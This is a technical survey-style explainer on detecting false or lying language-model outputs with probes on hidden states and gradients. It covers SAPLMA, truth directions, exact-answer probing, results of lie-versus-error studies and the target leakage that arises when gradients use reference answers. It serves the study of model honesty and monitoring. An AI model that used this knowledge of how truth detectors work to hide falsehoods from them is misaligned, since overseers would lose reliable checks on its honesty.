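# Detecting untruthful language model outputs from loss gradients and hidden states

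## What a classifier can read inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots write their replies by repeating this step, and the replies are fluent whether or not they are true. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "hallucination" for a plausible but factually incorrect response that the model gives with great confidence. Readers often cannot recognize such a response from its wording, so some researchers look for signs of falsehood in the numbers the network computes while producing its answer.

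Anyone who has a language model's weights can obtain two kinds of numbers, hidden states and gradients. The model already computes hidden states whenever it answers. Gradients take an extra computation, and the researcher must first choose a target to compare with the model's prediction. A small classifier, called a probe, then learns to use these numbers to separate true answers from false ones. The example throughout this section is a model that answers "Sydney" when a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?", when the correct answer is Canberra.

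### The forward pass

The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a learned table. This vector is the token's embedding. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, it has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers then revise it in turn. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what a layer does to the vector at position $i$. An attention block gathers information from that position and the earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block, which works on the one position alone, then makes an addition of its own:

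$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The vector $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, which many papers call an activation or a representation. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes it as the initial vector plus the sum of all updates up to that layer. In a 32-layer model, a probe at layer 20 therefore receives the initial vector plus the updates from the first 20 layers at that position, and nothing from the 12 layers above.

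The choice of position matters as much as the choice of layer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "capital" contains no information about Australia, which comes later in the question. Only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from there, so it is a natural place for a probe.

At the top of the network, a final matrix turns the last position's hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_k$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

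$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that "Sydney" has a probability of 0.55, "Canberra" 0.35 and all other tokens together 0.10, where each city counts as a single token for simplicity. A model that always picks the most likely token answers "Sydney", while one that samples from the distribution answers "Canberra" about one time in three. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again to produce the next one. The answer's tokens have hidden states too, so a probe can use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model answers, or those at the answer's tokens afterwards.

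### The loss and the backward pass

A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction lies from a target. Language models normally use cross-entropy. For a predicted distribution $p$ and a target distribution $q$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

If the target is a single token $t$, then $q$ is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, and the loss shrinks to $-\log p_t$. In the example it is 0.60 with "Sydney" as the target and 1.05 with "Canberra", since the model gave "Canberra" less probability. For a target text $r$ of several tokens after a question $x$, the usual loss is the average

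$$\mathcal{L}(x,r) = -\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Here the model receives the target's earlier tokens at each step, even if it would have generated different ones. The question's tokens serve only as input and add no terms to the sum.

The backward pass computes how the loss would change if each quantity in the network changed slightly. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time from the output to the input. It begins at the logits, where the derivative of the loss is $p_k - 1$ for the target token and $p_k$ for every other token. With "Canberra" as the target, the derivative is −0.65 at "Canberra" and +0.55 at "Sydney", with the remaining +0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. A negative value means that raising the logit would lower the loss. If the target is "Sydney",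 the values become −0.45 at "Sydney" and +0.35 at "Canberra", even though the question, the hidden states and the prediction are unchanged.

During training, an optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the model's weights, but a detector only reads them and leaves the model unchanged. It can read them at three places, which yield very different amounts of data.

The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, which means billions of numbers for a model of ordinary size. Take a weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $x_i$ into an output $z_i$ at each position. Katz and colleagues write its gradient as

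$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_i x_i^{\top}\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

The factor $x_i$ comes from the forward pass and $\delta_i$ is the error signal from later layers, so a weight gradient depends on both what the network computed and how the result differed from the target. A small classifier cannot take billions of inputs, so detection methods have to compress this gradient, for example to its norm or its similarity to a stored average.

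The gradient with respect to a hidden state, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_i^{l}$, has the same shape as the hidden state, so in the model above it contains 4,096 numbers for one token at one layer. Each number measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the matching entry of the hidden state.

Continuing the same computation down to the embeddings gives the gradient with respect to the input, which has one vector per token. The length of each vector roughly measures how sensitive the prediction is to that token. Ferrando and colleagues describe this use as input attribution, usually with a logit or a probability in place of the loss. A long vector at "Australia" and a short one at "the" would mean that the prediction depends, at least locally, more on the name of the country.

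### How a probe learns

Training a probe requires labeled outputs. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) collect and label them in a typical way. They give the model each question with the instruction "Answer the following question" and have it choose the most likely token at each step. A second language model compares the response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not answered. It labels "Sydney" incorrect. The researchers checked 500 of these labels by hand and found near-perfect agreement with human annotators.

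Next comes the extraction of features, meaning a fixed-length list of numbers for every output: a hidden state from a chosen layer and token, or some compressed form of a gradient. The simplest probe computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the feature vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting $w$ and $b$ until $s$ is high for the false outputs and low for the true ones. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries that leaves 4,097 numbers to fit. Some studies use a small neural network in place of the single weighted sum, but the examined model stays fixed in either case.

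With so many inputs and often only a few thousand training examples, a probe can easily learn patterns unrelated to truth, such as that the model tends to answer chemistry questions incorrectly. Researchers therefore test it on questions outside its training data, and a stricter test holds out whole subjects. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" (true) and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" (false). They fed these to a model, trained each probe on five topics, and tested it on the sixth.

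These two studies also differ in who wrote the text. Kamat and colleagues collect on-policy text, meaning answers that the examined model generated itself. The statements about hydrogen came from a table of chemical elements, so they are off-policy text, which the model is given but might never have produced. A detector in a real product must handle on-policy text.

### Accuracy and AUROC

A probe gives each answer a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as false. If a probe scores two false answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then a threshold of 0.5 catches one false answer, misses the other and wrongly flags the true answer scored 0.6, for an accuracy of 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches the second false answer, which raises accuracy to 80%.

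AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores above a randomly chosen true one. The example has six pairs of one false and one true answer. The false answer at 0.9 scores above all three true answers, and the one at 0.4 scores above all but the true answer at 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

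Accuracy also depends on how common false answers are. If 90 answers in 100 are true, a detector that labels every answer true is 90% accurate. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every pair of one true and one false answer is tied, and a tie counts as half. Kamat and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding examples until the two classes are the same size, so guessing between them is 50% accurate.

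### Errors and lies

"Sydney" is an untruthful answer to a question about Australia's capital whether the model is mistaken or lying, but what a detector could find depends on which it is. A mistaken model lacks the right answer, while a lying model states something that its internal evidence contradicts. A model that answers "Canberra" in ordinary use but "Sydney" when instructed to mislead the user is plausibly lying.

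Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguish two sources of false answers, neither of which requires intent. First, the model may not have learned the material well enough. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 instead of 152,643. Second, the training text may make a false answer likely, such as that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, which they call an imitative falsehood.

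Azaria and Mitchell describe a false statement that is hard to class as either an error or a lie. A model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The hidden states for the finished sentence might well mark it as false, although nothing in the process aimed to deceive anyone. Their paper's title uses the word "lying", but their labels record only whether a statement is true. Lin and colleagues note that it would be hard to establish systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it failed to give. Most datasets in this field also label falsehood rather than intent, so a good score on them is evidence that a classifier detects false statements in general, but leaves open whether it detects lies.

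Three datasets recur in the experiments, and all have faults described in a later section. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, which Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with sets of true and false reference answers. Any answer that avoids asserting a falsehood counts as truthful, including "No comment".

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA*, a much larger and plainer dataset, to test reading comprehension. It contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, with documents to support the answers. Detection studies instead use the questions to test what a model can recall.

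*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 35,000 samples. Of these, 30,000 contain a falsehood that ChatGPT was instructed to write, such as "Labour Party" where the right answer is "Conservative". The other 5,000 are ordinary ChatGPT replies in which human annotators marked any hallucinations.

### Four choices of loss target

A hidden state depends only on the text that the model has read. A gradient depends on the loss target as well, and studies that all speak of "gradient features" may have chosen quite different ones. There are four main options:

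- The reference answer. The loss is $-\log p(\text{Canberra})$, whatever the model actually said.
- The model's own answer, with the loss $-\log p(\text{Sydney})$. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, run one backward pass of this sort after the model has answered. Strictly, they differentiate the probability $p$ and not the loss. For a one-token answer $\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\nabla p / p$, so the two gradients lie along the same line and differ in sign and length.
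- A fixed reply. Kamat and colleagues use "Sure" and "Unfortunately" for every question, regardless of what the model would have answered.
- A divergence between two of the model's own predictions, for instance its next-token distribution $p$ with the question in view and its distribution $q$ with the question removed. A common measure is $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when the two agree.

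Training a probe on any of these requires reference answers to label the examples. A gradient towards the reference answer also requires the correct answer as part of the classifier's input for every new question. Benchmarks include that answer, so the gradient can be computed, but the input then contains information about the label that would be missing in real use, a fault called target leakage. The user who asked about Australia has only the question and the word "Sydney". That is enough to compute a gradient towards the model's own answer, towards a fixed reply, or from a divergence between two predictions. These three are label-free in the sense that computing them doesn't require the correct answer.

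## Classifiers that read hidden states

A probe on hidden states needs no loss target, so its input cannot include the reference answer. This makes hidden states the simplest internal signal to test. However, even a probe with a high score may have learned something that only correlates with truth in the dataset, and it may fail on text that the model wrote itself.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell named their method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations. They expected it to work because a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows. The text after "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably describe this as an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" may be about the other planets.

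Their dataset has 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled sentence templates from tables and made false statements by using a value from another random row. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and two people checked the results.

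They fed every statement to two models of 32 layers each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They trained separate probes for layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Each probe is a small neural network that takes the 4,096 entries, passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. That comes to about 1.09 million adjustable weights for roughly 5,000 training statements, so overfitting is an obvious worry. As a check, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random. The network then reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it can't simply memorise the set. Guessing would give about 50%, and the average accuracies on the held-out topics were:

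| Layer | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% |

Accuracy is lowest at the last layer in both models. Azaria and Mitchell had expected this because the last layer mostly serves to produce the next token. Accuracy varies even more by topic than by layer. At layer 16 of Llama 2, the probe reached 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training text contains more about cities. The same network scored 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. OPT-6.7b also scored 54% when prompted with a few labeled examples and asked whether a statement was true.

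Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer and got nearly the same figures, for instance 82.8% at layer 16 of Llama 2. The SAPLMA paper was vague about which token's hidden state it used, and they confirmed from its code that it was the last token's.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probes on statements that the model had written. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, had it write the next one, and discarded anything that made no factual claim. Three judges checked the remaining 245 statements on the web and found 48.6% of them true. Probes trained on the template dataset reached at best 64% accuracy on these statements, with an AUROC of 0.76. Accuracy was low relative to AUROC because the threshold of 0.5 was too low for this text, so the probe classified about 70% of the statements as true.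 When they chose a new threshold of 0.88 using 30% of the statements, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A product using this method would first need a labeled sample of the model's own output. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the statements when simply asked whether each was true.

### Truth or likely text

Random substitution produces sentences that hardly anyone would write. Any competent model gives "34" a very low probability after "The atomic number of Hydrogen is", and its hidden states will reflect that low probability. A probe could therefore score well on these data by detecting unlikely text rather than false statements.

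Azaria and Mitchell replied that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to its truth, because each extra word lowers the probability and rare words lower it further. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but their probe rated the second statement more likely to be true (0.62, against 0.03 for the first). The pair comes from a list of 14 examples, so it illustrates the point but doesn't settle it.

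Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the objection that truth probes only detect how likely a text is. They trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the token that the model LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. If the objection were right, a probe trained this way should also separate true statements from false ones. It beat guessing on some datasets but generally did poorly. It did especially badly on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less likely. For example, "The city of Zagreb is not in Japan" is true, but "Japan" is an unlikely word there. Probes trained only on the truth of numerical comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, got more than 92% right on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Likelihood can't easily explain that result, because it is roughly unrelated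 to truth in the comparisons.

Negation also caused trouble for the truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that SAPLMA's probes break down on statements with "not", and Marks and Tegmark found that probes from plain city statements transfer poorly to the negated versions. Their explanation is easiest to follow with the simple probe they introduce, the mass-mean probe. Its direction is the difference between the average hidden state of the true statements and that of the false ones:

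$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad s = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with truth along the direction $(1,1)$ and the association between a city and a country along $(-1,1)$. True plain statements are high on both features, so $\theta$ points along $(1,1)+(-1,1)=(0,2)$. True negated statements are high on truth but low on association, so $\theta$ points along $(1,1)-(-1,1)=(2,0)$. These directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained on one dataset cannot separate true from false statements in the other. Their average is $(1,1)$, the truth direction. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for plain and negated city statements are nearly perpendicular, and training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

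Both results fit the idea that the model has one truth direction, which is confounded with other features in narrow datasets. Marks and Tegmark also consider the possibility that the model uses different directions to represent the truth of different kinds of statement. Their experiments don't fully rule this out.

Servedio and colleagues addressed the objection by changing the data. They looked for false statements that are as likely under the model as the true ones, as measured by perplexity, which is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$ for the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the sentence's tokens. For each true statement, they filled the template with every other value in the table and computed the perplexity of each candidate. If the true statement was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact, assuming that the model had not learned it. Otherwise, they kept the false candidates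 whose perplexity was at most 10% above that of the true statement and sampled from these, favoring low perplexity. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original false version had "Cs" and the new one has "Tm".

On the five topics that come from tables, the layer-16 probe for Llama 2 averaged 83% accuracy on the original statements. On the new statements, it reached 74% when trained on the original data and 77% when trained on data of the new kind. For OPT-6.7b at layer 20, accuracy fell from 72% to about 64% with either kind of training data. Likelihood thus seems to explain part of SAPLMA's success but not most of it, at least in Llama 2. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because the filter removed facts the model probably didn't know. Accuracy was lowest on animals, at 58% to 63% in Llama 2, but only 116 statements remained on that topic.

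### The exact answer token

Template sentences end right after the word that makes them true or false, but chatbots rarely write this way. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the truth of the statement depends on "Hartford", but the last token may come several sentences later, when the hidden state mostly serves to complete a different statement.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measure how much this reduces detection performance. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text after them. They find these tokens by showing an instruction-following language model a few worked examples and having it extract the answer from the response. They then train a logistic regression on the hidden state at these tokens, using validation data to choose the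 layer.

They tested this on four models and ten datasets, using answers that the models generated with no limit on length. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on TriviaQA, Winobias (sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to) and math word problems. The first row is an untrained baseline, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens.

| Signal | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
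|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raises the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.18 for Mistral. For Llama 3, the gain is 0.13 on math but only 0.02 on TriviaQA. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe at every position, they found a strong signal right after the question, a decline as the response went on, a peak at the exact answer and a smaller rise towards the end.

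A probe at the end of the question reads the hidden state before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate whether this is the kind of question the model gets right. It still scores 0.76 on TriviaQA for Mistral, higher than the probe at the last generated token.

### Transfer between tasks

All the figures in that table come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on each of the others. They scored each pair by the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranks answers in exactly the wrong order counts as a success. Most pairs scored above 0.5, but under this scoring that is weaker evidence for a general truth signal than it would be with the ordinary AUROC. The scoring is reasonable for testing whether two datasets share a direction, but someone who deployed the probe wouldn't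 know to reverse its ranking.

Even with this allowance, transferred probes rarely beat the lowest-logit baseline, which needs no training. The information that carries over between tasks is therefore mostly already in the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, either among three datasets of factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles) or among three of common-sense reasoning.

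Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth, which is close to a possibility that Marks and Tegmark left open. In the account Marks and Tegmark prefer, each probe might have learned one shared truth direction mixed with features particular to its dataset, which would produce much the same result. Training on many tasks at once could help to distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the practical advice is to train on labeled examples of the task where the probe will be used. The later section on cleaner data and new domains covers transfer across languages and to deliberate lies.

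### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Given the end-of-question result, much of a probe's score may come from recognising hard questions. Servedio and colleagues' second dataset prevents probes from using question difficulty in this way. They had Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b answer each TriviaQA question ten times with random sampling, and GPT-4o mini checked the answers against the reference answer. They kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. For one question, Llama 2 wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" (true) and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere" (false).

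SAPLMA's classifier was trained on questions from 13 of 14 trivia websites and tested on the one left out. For Llama 2, its accuracy at the best layer averaged 59% and ranged from 54% to 65% across websites. For OPT-6.7b, the average was 58%. Adjusting the classifier's threshold didn't help. With Llama 2, SAPLMA was only 9 points better than guessing, down from 33 points on the template statements. Results on TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, were similar.

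Servedio and colleagues read this as a partial contradiction of Azaria and Mitchell, and suggest that open-domain trivia produces subtler facts than the templates do. The experiment's design may also explain the result. Half the answers to every question are correct, so the probe can't use a question's difficulty to predict whether an answer is correct. The questions are also ones the model is uncertain about, so any internal evidence is likely to be weak. Finally, the probe reads the last token, which was often a poor choice in Orgad and colleagues' experiments. The 59% result therefore seems to show that SAPLMA does poorly on uncertain answers, but not how well the best probes do in general.

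Some evidence suggests that a better probe can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral 7B and picked the one that their exact-answer probe scored highest. On TriviaQA, this made little difference for questions the model already mostly got right. For questions where the model gave the right answer and a wrong one about equally often, or usually gave the same wrong answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The probe can't produce that gain by detecting question difficulty, because all 30 candidates answer the same question.

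### A headline figure of 75%

Later work often reports a single accuracy for predicting whether an answer is correct. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) report about 75%, using a random forest (a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees) on the hidden state at the first output token. They used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 6,557 questions from TriviaQA, and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

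On TriviaQA, accuracy averages 74% across the six models, compared with 63% for always predicting the more common outcome. The AUROC is less impressive, averaging 0.68 and ranging from 0.62 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier for Gemma 2 9B is 78.5% accurate, but always predicting the more common outcome gives 73.5%.

The same hidden states contain more information than this classifier extracted. Liu, Jain and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the hidden states of intermediate layers to turn them into probabilities over tokens. For each layer, they computed a few summaries of these probabilities, such as the rank of the token that the model eventually chose and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads. A random forest on those summaries reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA. The comparison is not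 quite even, because the random forest used every layer while the hidden-state classifier used one layer and one token. Still, a low score for one probe is weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information that the probe can use to recover the label. Researchers then call the label decodable. This is a modest claim, and someone who reads only the text might also be able to recover the label.

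*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checks for this on Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers repeatedly. The test is to predict whether an answer will be correct from its first 48 tokens, using only answers that have not yet stated a result. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758, far above the 0.515 from surface features of the text. But DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned to read the same visible text, reached 0.770. Only 45 of the 412 answers were incorrect, which is too few to tell which method is better. The comparison does show that a weak text baseline can exaggerate the advantage of reading hidden states. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), even prompt length alone predicts whether code will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe.

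Even if a probe can read information from hidden states, the model may not use it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out that a model may ignore a feature that a probe can read, and may rely on one that the probe misses. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires intervening on its hidden states. Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of hidden states along the directions their probes had found, and LLaMA models then treated false statements in the prompt as true and true ones as false. The mass-mean directions affected the output more than those from logistic regression. For simple factual statements, the models therefore seem to use something close to what the probes read.

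Whether the model "believes" what the probe indicates is a separate question. Azaria and Mitchell use the word freely, and when a probe is right and the output is wrong, it is easy to imagine that the model knows the truth but states a falsehood. Liu, Casper and colleagues examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets of questions and factual claims. Their probes were more accurate than the models' answers, by less than one point for GPT-J on yes-or-no questions but by about 20 points (71.0% against 50.4%) on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

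If the models were hiding knowledge, the probe should often be confidently right where the model is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

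The probe had also learned from labeled examples, while the model answered without any. After Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the yes-or-no questions. Training can therefore account for much of the gap that looked like concealed knowledge. Each experiment used only one prompt format, and the models were far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may well differ today.

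## Gradients computed from the correct answer

Researchers with a labeled benchmark may well choose the reference answer as the loss target, because language models train on the same kind of loss. The gradient then contains information about the correct answer, and a probe can learn to compare that answer with the model's own. It could reach a near-perfect test score even if the model had no internal evidence about the truth.

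Target leakage of this kind is a form of data leakage, which *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines as a spurious relationship between a classifier's inputs and its labels that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Data leakage usually inflates the test score. The formulas for a gradient towards the reference answer show exactly how this happens.

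### How the target enters the gradient

At the logits, as in the Canberra example, the derivative of the loss is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. If $e_t$ is the vector with a 1 at the target $t$ and 0 everywhere else, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - e_t$$

Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is negative for the target and positive for every other entry. Anyone who sees this gradient can identify the target.

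Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model gives Paris a probability of 0.2, Lyon 0.7 and Rome 0.1. It answers "Lyon". The gradient depends on the target as follows:

| Loss target | Entry at Paris | Entry at Lyon | Entry at Rome | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

Suppose the user asks which city hosts Interpol's headquarters, and the model produces the same three probabilities. It answers "Lyon" again, this time correctly. With the reference answer as target, the France question yields the Paris row and the Interpol question yields the Lyon row. The entry at the model's answer is +0.7 for the error and −0.3 for the correct answer. For any question with a one-token answer, this entry is negative if the model's answer equals the reference answer and positive if it doesn't, so checking the sign gives the same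 result as comparing the two answers directly.

When the target is the model's own answer, both questions yield the Lyon row, whichever city is correct. The model's predictions were identical, so a classifier that receives only this gradient can't tell the error from the correct answer. In a real model, the hidden states behind those predictions would differ, so the model's own computation could also make the gradients at earlier layers differ.

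Many detection methods reduce a gradient to its norm, which discards the signs but keeps most of the leak. Take a model that always picks its most likely token $a$. If the answer is wrong, then $p_a \geq p_t$ and

$$\|p-e_t\|^2 \;\geq\; (1-p_t)^2 + p_a^2 \;\geq\; (1-p_t)^2 + p_t^2 \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the norm is at least 0.71. If the answer is right, the squared norm is at most $2(1-p_a)^2$, which is below ½ whenever the model gave its answer more than half of the probability. A threshold of 0.71 therefore separates right from wrong perfectly as long as the model is at least that confident. The two groups overlap only when it hesitates. For example, a correct answer at 0.36, with two rivals at 0.32 each, has a norm of 0.78. A wrong answer at 0.50, with the reference answer at 0.45 and a third option at 0.05, has a norm of 0.74.

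This detector would fail in deployment, where no reference answer is available. If the gradient is computed from the model's own answer instead, the norm for "Lyon" as the capital of France drops from 1.07 to 0.37, and the detector accepts the error. It would also accept every other answer to which the model gave more than half of the probability, including the confident errors that users most need it to catch.

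### Gradients at hidden states and weights

Probes usually read gradients further down in the network, where no single entry belongs to a token. The matrix $W$ that produces the logits, known as the unembedding matrix, has one row $w_k$ for each token, and $z = Wh$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(p - e_t) = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_t$$

This is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the vector of the target token. It leaves out the normalisation step that most models apply just before $W$.

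Suppose the token vectors had only two entries: (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for Lyon and (−1, 0) for Rome. The weighted average is (0.1, 0.7). Subtracting the vector for Paris gives (−0.9, 0.7), with a norm of 1.14, while subtracting the vector for Lyon gives (0.1, −0.3), with a norm of 0.32. The two parts of the formula nearly cancel when the model is confident and right, but if it is confident and wrong, they leave roughly the difference between the vectors of the wrong and the right answer.

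Katz and colleagues derive the same formula and describe the gradient as dominated by the target token's vector, which has the negative coefficient $p_t - 1$. They expect the logit lens, applied to this gradient, to show the target as the least likely token. In their main example, an edit makes a model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The gradient of the second matrix in a feed-forward block contains the vector for "Paris", and the update shifts the block's output towards that vector. This is useful for editing a model, where the editor chooses the new answer, but it also makes the target's vector easy to find in the gradient.

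The vector also reaches the earlier layers. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the backward pass carries a copy of the vector past every layer, and it contributes to the gradients of all the feed-forward blocks. As Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, point out, backpropagation is linear in the gradient it starts from when the input and the weights stay fixed. At layer $l$ of the last position, this gives

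$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{l}} = J_l^{\top}\, W^{\top}(p - e_t)$$

where $J_l$ contains the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to $h^l$. The model and the text determine $J_l$, $W$ and $p$, so the reference answer can enter only through $e_t$.

If the reference answer has several tokens, the gradient is an average over positions. The sign rule may then not hold exactly, because a token can be the target at one position and an unlikely alternative at another. Computing this loss also requires giving the model the earlier tokens of the reference answer as input, so the hidden states at those positions also leak part of the answer.

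On open questions, a probe that takes a single weighted sum of the gradient's entries may miss the leak, because the direction of $w_t$ changes with the correct answer. A probe that uses the gradient's norm would detect the leak easily, and a small neural network might too.

### True or false as the target

The leak is most complete when the target is one of two fixed words. Suppose a prompt contains the statement "Lyon is the capital of France" and asks whether it is true or false, and the researcher uses the dataset's label as the target. If the model puts all its probability on the two tokens "True" and "False", the gradient at the final hidden state is

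$$-(1-p_{\text{True}})\,(w_{\text{True}} - w_{\text{False}}) \quad\text{for a true statement,}$$
$$\phantom{-}p_{\text{True}}\,(w_{\text{True}} - w_{\text{False}}) \quad\text{for a false one.}$$

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A linear probe can therefore separate true statements from false ones by direction alone, with an AUROC of 1.0, even if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.5 for every statement. If the target is instead the word the model gives the higher probability, the direction shows only which word that is, so a probe that uses it can do no better than the model's answers.

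### Evidence from privacy research

No published truthfulness study appears to have made this error or identified it in another study. The case against these gradients relies on the derivation and on results from other tasks, mostly in privacy research. That research examines whether labels can be recovered from the gradients that several parties exchange when they train a network together without sharing their data.

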